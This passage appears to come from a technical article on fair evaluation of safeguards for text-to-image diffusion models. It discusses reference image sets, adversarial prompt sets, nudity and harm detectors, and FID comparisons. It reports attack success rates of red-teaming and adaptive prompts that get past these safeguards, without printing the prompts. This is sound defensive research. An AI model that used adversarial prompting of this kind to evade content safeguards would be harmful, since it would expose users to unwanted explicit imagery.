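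All experiments reportedly used the same reference images across all baselines. In the text-to-image tests, however, only runs that included Safe Denoiser used these images, whether on the base model alone or on top of SLD or SAFREE. ESD, RECE, SLD and SAFREE take no reference images themselves.

The 3,000-image set may also contain many harmless pictures, since no detector filtered it. Schramowski and colleagues found that the unmodified model produced unwanted content 39 percent of the time on I2P prompts. At that rate, only about 1,170 of the 3,000 images would show unwanted content, and the rest would weaken the correction or push it in irrelevant directions.

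The results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE lowered the average inappropriate probability only from 0.153 to 0.144. The probability rose from 0.144 to 0.161 for illegal activity and from 0.150 to 0.159 for shocking content. Rerunning the test with only the images a detector or a person judged inappropriate would show whether the harmless ones affect the results.

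### Larger sets blocked more

Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the nudity set from about 200 to 500 images. The attack success rate (ASR) of SAFREE with Safe Denoiser fell as the set grew. They plotted this result without giving exact values or naming the test prompts. In the plot, SAFREE alone has an ASR of about 0.60, which matches its 0.601 on MMA-Diffusion, where adding Safe Denoiser with the full set of 515 images lowered ASR to 0.469.

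A comparison that gave one method 200 images and another 500 could therefore favor the second because of its data. The diversity of the images probably matters too, since 500 near-copies of one picture would add little. *Safety-Guided Flow* concludes that a set should be large and diverse, but it bases this on the same plot and expects the trend to hold for SGF without testing it. A stronger test would draw several random subsets of each size and retune $\eta$ whenever the size changes.

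Larger reference sets slow Safe Denoiser only slightly. Added to SAFREE, it took 4.24 seconds per generated image with 515 reference images and 4.29 with 3,000. SGF slowed down more, from 4.32 seconds with 515 reference images to 4.70 with 3,200, because it sorts the distances to all reference images each time it acts.

### What happens when methods share the images

*Safety-Guided Flow* reuses the 515 images for both SGF and Safe Denoiser and includes them in its supplementary material. It does not repeat the 3,000-image test. The numbers of unsafe images in the table are calculated from the reported ASR.

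| Method | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 38 | 73 | 881 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 28 | 61 | 481 |
| SLD + SGF | 18 | 41 | 297 |
| SAFREE | 22 | 41 | 601 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 10 | 24 | 469 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 4 | 19 | 423 |

SGF left fewer unsafe images than Safe Denoiser in all six comparisons, and better reference images cannot be the reason, because both methods used the same ones. But their settings still differed. SGF acted during the first 40 percent of the generation process, almost twice as long as Safe Denoiser. It also recalculates its bandwidth from the distances to the nearest reference images, so changing the reference set changes how far each image's influence reaches.

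The SGF paper also uses more than one configuration. Its main nudity results use a strength of 0.0015 and a 40 percent window, while its tests of different windows start from a strength of 0.03 and a 20 percent window. A paper that uses SGF as a baseline should therefore report the strength and window along with the reference images.

**Sparse Repellency** is an older method that also steers away from reference images. *Shielded Diffusion* (2024), which introduced it, places a sphere of radius $r$ around each image and corrects the estimate only when it falls inside a sphere. The correction is

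$$\sum_n \max\!\left(\frac{r}{d_n} - 1,\; 0\right)\left(\hat x_0 - x^{(n)}\right)$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the estimate of the finished image. With one reference image, this moves the estimate exactly to the surface of the sphere. If spheres overlap, the pushes can cancel, so the method guarantees an image outside the spheres only when they are all separate. *Shielded Diffusion* reports no such problem in practice, even with 1.2 million reference images. Safe Denoiser can fail in the same way. With reference images at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and an estimate at (0, 0), the unsafe average equals the estimate and the correction is zero.

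Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on shared data, but not on the 515 nudity images. In one test, the methods had to stop a model trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes from drawing Chihuahuas, with photographs of Chihuahuas as the reference set. A classifier recognized 68 percent of the unmodified model's Chihuahua images as Chihuahuas, but none of the images generated with either method.

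Both methods also damaged the other 999 classes, where the share of images that the classifier recognized correctly fell from 76 percent to 14 percent with Safe Denoiser and to 1 percent with Sparse Repellency. Kim and colleagues gave Sparse Repellency what they call a large radius, 300, and do not report trying others. Sparse Repellency's near-total failure on unrelated classes suggests that the radius was too large, so the comparison is weak evidence that Safe Denoiser has the better mechanism.

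In another test, the methods steered a face generator away from 1,000 photographs of women. Sparse Repellency lowered the share of female faces from 64.0 to 53.1 percent, slightly more than Safe Denoiser, which lowered it to 55.6 percent. But Sparse Repellency worsened FID from 109.07 to 130.52, while Safe Denoiser improved it to 96.57.

*Safety-Guided Flow* shows how much the strength setting can matter when methods use the same reference images. Without access to the Sparse Repellency code, the paper compared its own version of that method with SGF on Stable Diffusion 3. Both methods steered away from the same 50 training photographs per ImageNet class to make the generated images more varied.

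| Guidance scale | Strength | FID, Sparse Repellency | FID, SGF | FID, unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 48.50 | 31.81 | 29.77 |
| 3.5 | 0.03 | 32.77 | 31.95 | 29.77 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 34.58 | 35.87 | 34.58 |

At a guidance scale of 3.5, changing the strength shrinks SGF's lead over Sparse Repellency from 16.69 points to 0.82. At a guidance scale of 5.5 and a strength of 1, Sparse Repellency does better. The two methods use the strength in different formulas, so the same value does not make their corrections equally strong.

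### When methods take different kinds of input

Many safeguards, such as CALM and STG, cannot use a reference set. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) introduced EBSG, which combines keywords and images.

| Safeguard | Information about unwanted content |
|---|---|
| SLD, SAFREE | A text description or keywords |
| CALM | Unsafe terms paired with harmless alternatives |
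| Safe Denoiser, SGF | Example images, plus the text input of any safeguard they are added to |
| STG | A detector |
| EBSG | Unsafe keywords paired with harmless ones, plus example images |

Methods should be compared with equal information because extra information can make a method's mechanism look better than it is. Kim and colleagues tested keywords and images separately and together on MMA-Diffusion. ASR was 0.962 with neither, 0.601 with SAFREE's keywords, 0.633 with Safe Denoiser's images and 0.469 with both. The combination did better than either alone, so the images probably contribute something that the keywords do not. A text-only method could lose to the combination because it lacks that information, even if its own mechanism is good.

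Kil and colleagues tested EBSG on 60 prompts from each of the seven I2P categories and used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to rate the results. On average, it rated 73.6 percent of EBSG's images as safe or partly safe, against 57.6 percent for SAFREE with Safe Denoiser, the best competing method. Without example images, EBSG's rate was 65.0 percent, so the example images account for slightly more than half of its 16-point lead.

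EBSG's remaining lead may not come from its mechanism alone. Its keyword lists divide each category into narrower groups, such as weapon threats and blood within violence, and pair unsafe terms with harmless ones. The researchers also tuned most of its settings separately for each category.

The case for letting each method use its intended input is that a method may be built around that input. Without images, Safe Denoiser has nothing to steer away from. Images can also specify content that a keyword filter would miss. Kim and colleagues used a prompt about Barbie and famous paintings that named neither Edvard Munch nor *The Scream*, yet Stable Diffusion v1.4 imitated the painting. With four versions of *The Scream* as references, Safe Denoiser removed the style and kept Barbie.

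Someone choosing a system to deploy should therefore test each method with the input it will have once deployed. Kim and colleagues point out that images collected to train a safety filter can also serve as references. A company without such a collection has to account for the work of building one, and it may not be allowed to keep examples of some illegal content.

To compare mechanisms, researchers can give the same images to every method that accepts images and the same keywords to every method that accepts keywords. A comparison between an image method and a keyword method still tests each mechanism together with its input. The result is easier to interpret when the method with less information wins. For example, DSC uses no reference images but beat SGF on MMA-Diffusion when both were added to SAFREE, so reference images cannot explain its lead. If SGF had won, its images might have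 been the reason.

Two extra runs would help separate the input from the mechanism:

- **Harmless reference images.** Replace the unsafe set with the same number of ordinary pictures. If the safeguard blocks just as much, it probably works by disturbing generation, not by avoiding unsafe content.
- **Keywords from the images.** Caption the unsafe images and give the main terms to the text-only methods. If they catch up, the difference came mostly from information.

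### Overlap between reference images and test prompts

Reference images can leak test data. If a test prompt was also used to generate a reference image, the safeguard has already received an example of what it should avoid. With the same seed and settings, that example could even be the exact image the unmodified model would produce in the test.

This may affect UnlearnDiff, whose prompts very probably come from I2P, the source of the 515 reference images. Neither Kim and colleagues nor *Safety-Guided Flow* says where the prompts came from, but the 27 left out of the original 143 belonged to other categories that I2P also includes, such as self-harm and shocking content. Comparing the two public prompt lists would confirm the source or rule it out in minutes.

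If all 116 prompts are in I2P, roughly 93 of them could have supplied a reference image, since that is about how many give a nude probability above 0.6 on the unmodified model. The results show no obvious sign of a large advantage, however:

| Method added | Cut in ASR, Ring-A-Bell | Cut in ASR, UnlearnDiff | Cut in ASR, MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Denoiser, to SLD | 26% | 16% | 45% |
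| SGF, to SLD | 53% | 44% | 66% |
| Safe Denoiser, to SAFREE | 54% | 41% | 22% |
| SGF, to SAFREE | 82% | 54% | 30% |

UnlearnDiff never has the largest cut, but this does not rule out an effect, because the prompt sets differ in other ways. A clean test would be to remove every reference image whose prompt is in the test set and rerun the safeguard.

Tests on I2P itself carry a greater risk of overlap. A random set of 3,000 images from the 4,703 prompts would include images for about 38 of every 60 test prompts. Anyone who runs Safe Denoiser or SGF on I2P, as Kil and colleagues did, needs to keep the reference and test prompts separate. The ImageNet test in *Safety-Guided Flow* shows one way to do this, taking reference images from the training photographs and measuring variety against separate validation photographs.

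### Reference images chosen by the scoring detector

NudeNet selected the 515 reference images and, with the same threshold of 0.6, also determines the ASR. Nudity that NudeNet tends to miss is therefore rare in the reference set and rarely counts as a failure. The safeguard could learn to avoid what NudeNet recognizes and still be less safe than its score suggests.

Human ratings in *Decoupled Safety Control* fit this concern. Five PhD students judged the MMA-Diffusion images without knowing which method had produced them:

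| Method | Unsafe rate, NudeNet | Unsafe rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| SLD + SGF | 0.297 | 0.441 |
| SLD + DSC | 0.169 | 0.153 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 0.423 | 0.479 |
| SAFREE + DSC | 0.167 | 0.131 |

People found more unsafe images than NudeNet did among SGF's outputs, but fewer among those of DSC, which has no reference set. The choice of reference images could explain this difference, but the two methods also change pictures in different ways. Repeating the SGF run with reference images chosen by hand or with another detector would test the first explanation directly.

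### Publishing the set or a way to rebuild it

Kim and colleagues attached the 515 nudity images to their paper and promised to include the 3,000-image set, which was too large to attach, in their public code repository. To recreate either set exactly from the written description, another group would also need the seeds and sampling settings for the images, the NudeNet version for the nudity set, and the list of randomly chosen prompts for the larger set.

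If researchers cannot publish the images, they can publish the details needed to regenerate them, along with a hash of each file (a short code that changes if the file changes). Others can then rebuild the set and check that it matches. Small hardware differences can change a hash even when two pictures look identical, so it also helps to publish the detector's score for each image.

A record should also name the encoder that turns the images into latents. Sparse Repellency, for example, measures distances between latents rather than pixels. A different encoder can change the distances between the same images, so a radius that worked on one base model may be too large or too small on another.

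## Using the same test prompts and detectors

A comparison should test every method on the same prompts and check all the images with the same detector. If a paper names only "Ring-A-Bell" and "NudeNet", readers can't tell whether it did this, because researchers use different selections of Ring-A-Bell prompts and turn NudeNet's output into an unsafe rate in different ways.

### One name, several selections

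The table lists the prompt sets that appear most often in these comparisons. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for prompts that get past safeguards.

| Prompt set | Origin | Full size | Selections in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | Prompts from real users, seven categories of harm | 4,703 | Whole set or samples by category |
| Ring-A-Bell (nudity) | Red-teaming without access to the inside of a model | 285 | 79 |
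| UnlearnDiff | Prompts that can lead to unsafe images | 143 | 116 on nudity |
| MMA-Diffusion | Red-teaming with full access to a model, no explicit wording | 1,000 in the usual selection | 1,000 or 400 |
| CoPro | Safe and unsafe prompts about 723 concepts | 226,104 | 10,000 |
| NSFW-56k | Sexually explicit prompts | About 56,000 | 1,000 at random |

*Decoupled Safety Control* used the same 79, 116 and 1,000 prompts from the three adversarial sets as Kim and colleagues. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* used the same 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts but only 400 from MMA-Diffusion. The 79 prompts are just over a quarter of the original Ring-A-Bell set and come from the code repositories of RECE and SAFREE, two methods that often appear in the comparisons. Running the other 206 prompts would show whether the selection happens to suit those two methods.

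The choice of test prompts can change every score in a table. Kim and colleagues left out 27 UnlearnDiff prompts on subjects such as self-harm, which a nudity detector would rarely flag. On the remaining 116, they report a rate of 0.809 for the unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4, or about 94 unsafe images. If the other 27 prompts produced no unsafe images, including them would lower the rate to about 0.66. Yoon and colleagues report 0.697 for the unmodified model, which is consistent with 99 unsafe images from 142 prompts and close to the rate expected from the larger set. Copying a method's score from the larger set into a table based on the smaller one would therefore make that method look safer than it is.

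Randomly sampled prompts also need to be recorded, because another group can repeat the test only with the same prompts. Kim and colleagues drew their 10,000 CoPro prompts evenly across seven categories and checked that the unmodified model's average score matched an earlier paper's. Publishing the prompts' index numbers is enough, and it avoids reprinting explicit text.

### Why Ziv and Sharif moved away from I2P

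I2P is the most widely used of these sets, but Ziv and Sharif found that its prompts were not explicit enough. So they used NSFW-56k for their main nudity tests and reported I2P results separately. The table shows NudeNet rates for two of their few-step models. SPEED is a closed-form edit that refines UCE.

| Method | FLUX Schnell, NSFW-56k | FLUX Schnell, I2P | FLUX SCFM, NSFW-56k | FLUX SCFM, I2P |
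|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2348 | 0.0432 | 0.3282 | 0.0632 |
| EraseAnything | 0.1608 | 0.0401 | 0.1628 | 0.0393 |
| ESD | 0.1788 | 0.0269 | 0.0842 | 0.0175 |
| UCE | 0.1824 | 0.0332 | 0.2780 | 0.0506 |
| SPEED | 0.2102 | 0.0345 | 0.3084 | 0.0538 |
| DICE | 0.0456 | 0.0134 | 0.0526 | 0.0184 |

On I2P, about 95 percent of the unmodified models' images pass the detector, so a safety method can show little improvement. The explicit prompts produce five times as many unsafe images.

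Ziv and Sharif write that I2P preserves the relative order of the methods, which is mostly true. But ESD moves slightly ahead of DICE on FLUX SCFM, and EraseAnything falls from second place to last on FLUX Schnell, where it removes 32 percent of the unsafe images from explicit prompts and only 7 percent of those from I2P. This may be because EraseAnything works partly by reducing attention to the concept's name, which many I2P prompts do not contain.

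NSFW-56k therefore tests whether a model refuses to draw what a user openly requests, while I2P tests how often unwanted content appears in response to less explicit prompts. Anyone running a service for the general public has reason to care about both.

### Prompts tuned against another model

Adversarial prompts work best against the model or kind of model that their creators targeted. MMA-Diffusion prompts have a higher attack success rate (ASR) than Ring-A-Bell prompts on Stable Diffusion v1.4 (0.962 versus 0.797), but a much lower one on the 4-step MeanFlow model.

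The choice of test prompts can even reverse a comparison of base models. In *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, the unmodified MeanFlow is less safe than the 8-step FLUX model on Ring-A-Bell (0.709 against 0.646) but safer on MMA-Diffusion (0.417 against 0.665). Results from only one of these sets would not justify calling either model safer.

Prompt sets can also favor one kind of method. Kim and colleagues point out that MMA-Diffusion prompts contain no explicit nudity terms, which makes them difficult for safeguards that rely on text. In their test, SLD removed 40 percent of the unsafe images on Ring-A-Bell and 8 percent on MMA-Diffusion. Testing only on MMA-Diffusion would therefore suggest that SLD has little effect.

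A fixed list has another weakness: nobody tuned it to the safety method under test. Ziv and Sharif also used UnlearnDiff as an attack, with access to the full model, so that it could adapt to each protected model. The results for SD3.5 Turbo differ sharply from those on Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts do not depend on the tested model:

| Method on SD3.5 Turbo | Ring-A-Bell | Adaptive UnlearnDiff attack |
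|---|---|---|
| None | 0.726 | 0.941 |
| ESD | 0.195 | 0.706 |
| UCE | 0.611 | 0.882 |
| DICE | 0.123 | 0.265 |

On Ring-A-Bell, ESD seems nearly as safe as DICE, but under the adaptive attack it produces more than twice as many unsafe images as DICE. FLUX SCFM shows the opposite pattern. DICE has a clear lead over ESD on Ring-A-Bell (0.224 against 0.415) but only a small one under the adaptive attack (0.500 against 0.545).

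The adaptive scores come from few prompts. They are consistent with sets of 34 prompts for SD3.5 Turbo, 44 for FLUX SCFM and 33 for FLUX Schnell. If so, DICE's remaining lead on FLUX SCFM is two prompts. The different totals also suggest that the three models were not tested on the same prompts, so it is safer to compare scores within a model than between models.

When an attack adapts its prompts to each model, the safety methods cannot all be tested on identical prompts. The comparison is still fair if the attack starts from the same prompts for every method and gets the same number of attempts and the same access to each model.

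### How NudeNet's output becomes a rate

For each body part it detects, NudeNet returns a box, a class such as "exposed buttocks" and a confidence between 0 and 1. To calculate an unsafe rate, researchers have to decide which classes count as unsafe, what confidence to require and how to combine several boxes into one verdict.

Ziv and Sharif call an image unsafe if NudeNet finds at least one of five explicit classes with a confidence above 0.2, the detector's default threshold. The classes are exposed buttocks, anus, female breasts, female genitals and male genitals. Kim and colleagues call an image unsafe if its "nude class probability" exceeds 0.6, and *Decoupled Safety Control* follows them. How to combine several detection boxes into one probability is unclear from this definition, but one way would be to take the highest confidence among the explicit classes.

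Four invented images show how much the rule matters:

| Image | Detection | Five explicit classes, above 0.2 | Five explicit classes, above 0.6 | Any exposed body part, above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred nude figure | Female breast, 0.45 | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Clear nude figure | Female breast, 0.85 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Man swimming | Male chest, 0.90 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
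| Clothed portrait | Face, 0.95 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Unsafe rate | | 50% | 25% | 75% |

If the detection threshold is high, a method can score better by making nudity blurry or partly hidden, because this lowers the detector's confidence. A method can also score worse for drawing swimmers if the detector's class list is broad. These effects vary by method, so a reader cannot convert one paper's rate into another's by multiplying by a fixed factor.

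The version of the detector can also matter, because NudeNet is a family of models. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* used the smaller 320n variant when it tried NudeNet as a guide for its own safeguard. Kim et al. and *Decoupled Safety Control* link to NudeNet's public repository, but a link alone does not identify the version, since the repository can change after a paper appears.

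The same problem affects Q16, which detects broader kinds of harm. Kim and colleagues average its probabilities, *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* counts images above 0.6 as unsafe, and Ziv and Sharif count only those above 0.9. An image with a probability of 0.7 is included in the first test's average as 0.7, but counts as unsafe in the second test and safe in the third.

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by publishing the detector's raw output for every image, along with the version and the rule they used. Anyone can then apply a different threshold or class list without generating or viewing the images again.

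### Two detectors on the same images

Ziv and Sharif scored their images with both NudeNet and SD-Checker. SD-Checker uses CLIP to measure how similar an image is to each of a fixed list of unsafe concepts, rather than looking for body parts. It flags the image if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold.

NudeNet flagged 1,216 (24 percent) of 5,000 images from the unmodified SD3.5 Large, while SD-Checker flagged 2,708 (54 percent) of the same images. SD-Checker probably flags many suggestive pictures in which nobody is fully exposed. Whether those pictures should count depends on what the safety method is supposed to prevent.

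The choice of detector also changes how effective a method appears. These are the reductions in the unsafe rate on SD3.5 Turbo:

| Method | Reduction, NudeNet | Reduction, SD-Checker |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | 90% | 35% |
| ESD | 53% | 14% |
| UCE | 30% | 13% |
| SPEED | 10% | 4% |
| EraseAnything | 7% | 0.3% |

Both detectors rank the five methods in the same order on this model. However, the claim that DICE removes nine tenths of unsafe images depends on which detector is used, and ESD's clear lead over UCE almost disappears under SD-Checker.

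The order also depends on the detector on FLUX Schnell, where EraseAnything scores better than ESD on NudeNet (0.1608 against 0.1788) but worse on SD-Checker (0.5258 against 0.4706). Ziv and Sharif describe the two detectors as consistent with each other, and both give the same main results, including DICE's lead on all three few-step models. They are less reliable for ranking methods with similar scores.

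### Four detectors and five people

*Decoupled Safety Control* compares four automatic detectors with the five students' blind ratings on the same 1,000 MMA-Diffusion images per method. ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4 are safety classifiers from Google and Meta. The table gives the share of images that each judge found unsafe.

| Method | NudeNet | Q16 | ShieldGemma 2 | Llama Guard 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
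| SLD + SGF | 0.297 | 0.312 | 0.431 | 0.402 | 0.441 |
| SLD + DSC | 0.169 | 0.181 | 0.128 | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.514 | 0.487 | 0.479 |
| SAFREE + DSC | 0.167 | 0.174 | 0.072 | 0.069 | 0.131 |

DSC beats SGF under every judge, whether the researchers add them to SLD or to SAFREE. This supports DSC's lead much more strongly than the NudeNet scores alone. SLD + SGF also produces fewer unsafe images than SAFREE + SGF under every judge.

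The size of DSC's lead is less certain. On SLD, it is 12.8 percentage points when measured by NudeNet and 28.8 when measured by human judges. NudeNet therefore understated the advantage of the paper's own method, so using NudeNet for the main results did not favor that method. SLD + SGF's lead over SAFREE + SGF also shrinks, from 12.6 points under NudeNet to 3.8 under human judges.

Detectors can agree with each other and still be wrong. NudeNet and Q16 differ by at most 1.5 points for any method, yet both differ from the human rate for SLD + SGF by about 13 points or more. ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4 are much closer to the human rate for that method, but they flag only about half as many SAFREE + DSC images as people do. No single correction factor would convert any detector's scores into human ones.

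The paper's account of the test gives only overall rates, which can be equal even when judges disagree about which images to flag. Two judges could each flag 300 images out of 1,000 and have only 100 in common. A table of how often each detector and the human raters agreed on the same image would show such disagreement, as would a measure of agreement among the five raters.

Changing the judge had a different effect on CoPro, which covers seven kinds of harm:

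| Method | Q16, average probability | ShieldGemma 2 | Llama Guard 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 0.170 | 0.198 | 0.189 | 0.183 |
| SLD + DSC | 0.131 | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.119 |
| SAFREE | 0.153 | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.130 |
| SAFREE + DSC | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.107 |

DSC again helps on every measure, but it helps SAFREE more than SLD in the automatic scores and SLD more than SAFREE in the human ratings. It lowers SAFREE's score by 42 percent when measured with Q16 and by 18 percent when rated by people. The difference between SLD + DSC and SAFREE + DSC is large in the automatic scores and small in the human ratings.

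Human ratings take time and expose people to disturbing images, so Ziv and Sharif relied on automatic detectors. A compromise is to have people rate a random sample of each method's images, including some that the detector did not flag. Rating only the flagged images would reveal false alarms but none of the unsafe images that the detector missed.

### Guiding and scoring with the same detector

Some safeguards use a detector during image generation. STG, for instance, is designed to lower a detector's unsafe score, and according to *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, that detector is NudeNet. If researchers then use NudeNet to compute STG's ASR, they are evaluating STG with the same detector whose score it is designed to lower.

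A simple model shows the problem. Suppose a detector's score for an image $x$ is

$$g(x) = u(x) + e(x)$$

where $u$ is how unsafe the image really is and $e$ is the detector's error. A safeguard can lower $g$ by making the image safer or by exploiting the error. If an image goes from $u = 0.8$ and $e = 0$ to $u = 0.7$ and $e = -0.2$, its score falls from 0.8 to 0.5. It now passes a threshold of 0.6, though it is hardly any safer. A second detector with unrelated errors would on average still score it at 0.7.

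VESFlow also needs a detector to guide it, so it uses a different model to score the images. In the nudity runs, the guide was an open detector from LAION, an organization that publishes image datasets, and NudeNet scored the images. When NudeNet was the guide, the scoring was done by LLaVA and GPT-4o, two models that can answer questions about pictures. VESFlow had similar safety results with either guide.

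That test shows that VESFlow does not depend on one particular detector, but it does not measure how much using the same detector for guidance and scoring would have inflated the results. Researchers could measure this by scoring both versions with both detectors. If each version scored unusually well on the detector that guided it, the difference would indicate the size of the bias.

A shared detector does not guarantee a good score. In the VESFlow comparison, NudeNet scored STG's images, yet STG did slightly worse than the unmodified 8-step FLUX model on the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts.

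Different detectors can make similar mistakes if they rely on the same underlying model. For violence, VESFlow trained its own guide with the same design as the LAION detector, which works on CLIP's description of an image. It then scored the results with Q16, which also uses CLIP. A detector that does not use CLIP would be a stronger check.

When a vision-language model judges the images, the unsafe rate can depend on how the question is worded and how refusals are counted. The researchers asked LLaVA about bare breasts, exposed genitals and sexual acts, and asked GPT-4o about buttocks as well. GPT-4o refused to score some images, and the researchers counted every refusal as unsafe. Excluding those images would have lowered the unsafe rate, so a paper should report both the wording of the question and the number of refusals.

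Detectors can also influence a result before the final scoring, for example when researchers use them to select the unsafe reference images or the best settings for a method. Ideally, the detector used for final scoring should not have been used in any of these steps.

### Scoring the removal of an object

When the unwanted concept is an object, such as a breed of dog, researchers usually replace the safety detector with an image classifier. It gives each picture a probability for every label in a fixed list, often the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, express the goal of erasure as

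$$P_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\,[x \in X_{\text{target}}] \le \delta$$

Here $c$ is a prompt for the erased concept, $x$ is an image the edited model generates from it, and $\delta$ is the failure rate the evaluator will tolerate. In a test, the combination of classifier and scoring rule determines which images belong to the unwanted set $X_{\text{target}}$, because the formula does not specify them.

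Under a top-1 rule, an image counts as showing an object only if the object's label is the most probable one, while under a top-5 rule the label only has to be among the five most probable. If a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.40 for "toy terrier" and 0.35 for "Chihuahua", the image counts as a success for Chihuahua removal under top-1 and a failure under top-5.

Top-5 is therefore stricter for the erased object, where low accuracy is good, and more lenient for the objects the model should keep, where high accuracy is good. Switching rules makes a method look better on one and worse on the other, so scores under different rules do not belong in the same column.

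Overlapping labels cause a related problem. ImageNet has separate labels for "cassette player" and "tape player", so if an edited model still draws cassette players but the classifier labels them tape players, the removal wrongly counts as a success. Merging the two labels fixes this, but merging too many can make a successful removal count as a failure. For example, Kim and colleagues accept a result that looks like a golden retriever in their Chihuahua test, but it would fail if all dogs shared one label. Researchers should choose which labels to merge before they see any results and use the same merged labels for every method.

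The choice of objects for the preservation half matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues prove that an edit like UCE's can disturb concepts it was meant to preserve. If a preserved concept overlaps with the erased one by $\lambda$, the edit changes the preserved concept's output at least $\lambda$ times as much as the erased concept's. A test that erases Chihuahuas and then checks only trucks and churches would probably miss most of this damage.

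Their own method allows only edits that leave the edited layers' outputs exactly unchanged for a chosen list of concepts. Testing preservation on that same list would therefore favor the method. A fair test also includes objects that were not on any method's list, some of them closely related to the erased object.

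## Measuring image quality against the same captions and images

A safety method is of little use if it also ruins ordinary images. Researchers usually check for this damage with FID and CLIP score on COCO captions, and both scores depend on which captions they choose. FID also depends on the number of images and on the quality reference set, the images it compares the generated ones with.

### What FID compares

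To compute FID, a program passes every image through Inception, an image-recognition network, and keeps 2,048 numbers from a late layer as a description of the picture. It then compares these numbers, the image's features, between the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_r$ are the average features of the generated and reference images, so the first term is the squared distance between the averages. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_r$ record how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The second term uses the trace, Tr, which adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, and is zero if both sets vary in the same way.

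With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(m_g - m_r)^2 + (s_g - s_r)^2$, where $m$ is the feature's average and $s$ is its standard deviation. If the feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 in the generated images, and 6 and 3 in the reference images, the FID is 1 + 4 = 5.

FID does not use the captions, so shuffling the images among them would leave it unchanged. Results in *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026), which introduces a safeguard that rewrites risky prompts, show why this matters. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, ESD raised FID only from 32.34 to 34.41 but lowered the CLIP score from 33.42 to 27.21. UCE raised FID to 46.12 but lowered the CLIP score only to 31.84. ESD looks less harmful by FID and UCE by CLIP score, so a comparison needs both.

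### Fewer images give a higher FID

FID computed from a limited sample is on average higher than it would be with unlimited images. Even if the generated and reference images have the same true average, a sample average that is slightly too high or too low produces a positive squared distance, so these errors raise FID instead of canceling out.

For independent samples of $N_g$ generated and $N_r$ reference images, errors in the averages add an expected $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_g)/N_g + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_r)/N_r$ to the score. Errors in the covariance matrices usually matter more, because each matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate.

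This bias also depends on the model, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a model matches its reference set perfectly, the reference statistics are exact, and the features are normally distributed with a total variance of $V$ spread equally over $d$ directions. With $N$ images, errors in the covariance add about $V(d+1)/(4N)$ to FID. For $V = 100$ and $N = 10{,}000$, that is 0.25 if the images vary in 100 directions and 1.0 if they vary in 400. Subtracting the same constant from every method's FID would therefore not remove the bias.

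*Decoupled Safety Control* reports FID for the same methods on the first 10,000 captions of a COCO set and on all 30,000:

| Method | FID, 10,000 captions | FID, 30,000 captions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE + DSC | 20.95 | 17.14 | 3.81 |
| SLD + DSC | 32.68 | 26.54 | 6.14 |

On the first 10,000 captions, SAFREE + DSC had an FID of 20.95 and SAFREE + SGF had 23.73, so DSC led by 2.78 points. Comparing DSC's 30,000-caption score of 17.14 with SGF's 10,000-caption score would make the lead appear to be 6.59 points. The extra 3.81 points, which are more than DSC's real lead, come from the difference in caption count.

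If the bias is inversely proportional to the number of images, each method's two scores imply an FID with unlimited images of about 15.2 for SAFREE + DSC and 23.5 for SLD + DSC. The 10,000-caption scores would then be too high by 5.7 and 9.2 points, respectively.

These estimates are rough because the two sets differ in which captions they contain as well as how many. CLIP score is an average, so the number of captions does not bias it, yet for SLD + DSC it rose from 28.65 to 29.05 on the full set. The first 10,000 captions may be slightly harder than the rest, which could explain part of the change in FID. Computing FID on several random subsets of the 30,000 existing images would separate the effect of sample size from the effect of caption choice.

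Readers cannot tell the sample size from the name of a caption set. Kim and colleagues label their quality scores "COCO-30K" but computed FID from 10,000 images. *Decoupled Safety Control* uses the same label for a test on Stable Diffusion 3, where it reports 17.54 for SAFREE + DSC and 22.99 for SAFREE alone. The 22.99 is identical to Kim and colleagues' score, but it is unclear how many images were used for the 17.54. If it was 30,000, and the larger sample lowered FID by about 3.81 points, as on Stable Diffusion v1.4, the difference in sample size would account for about 70 percent of the apparent gain.

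*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* used an even smaller sample of 1,000 COCO captions and reports much higher FIDs, 62.31 for the unmodified FLUX.1-lite-8B and 62.07 with VESFlow. With 1,000 images, the estimated covariance can capture variation in at most 999 of the 2,048 directions. Kim and colleagues' lower score of 25.04 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 therefore does not show that the older model makes better pictures. The base models and step counts also differ, so the sample size accounts for an unknown part of the gap.

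### Preparing the images the same way

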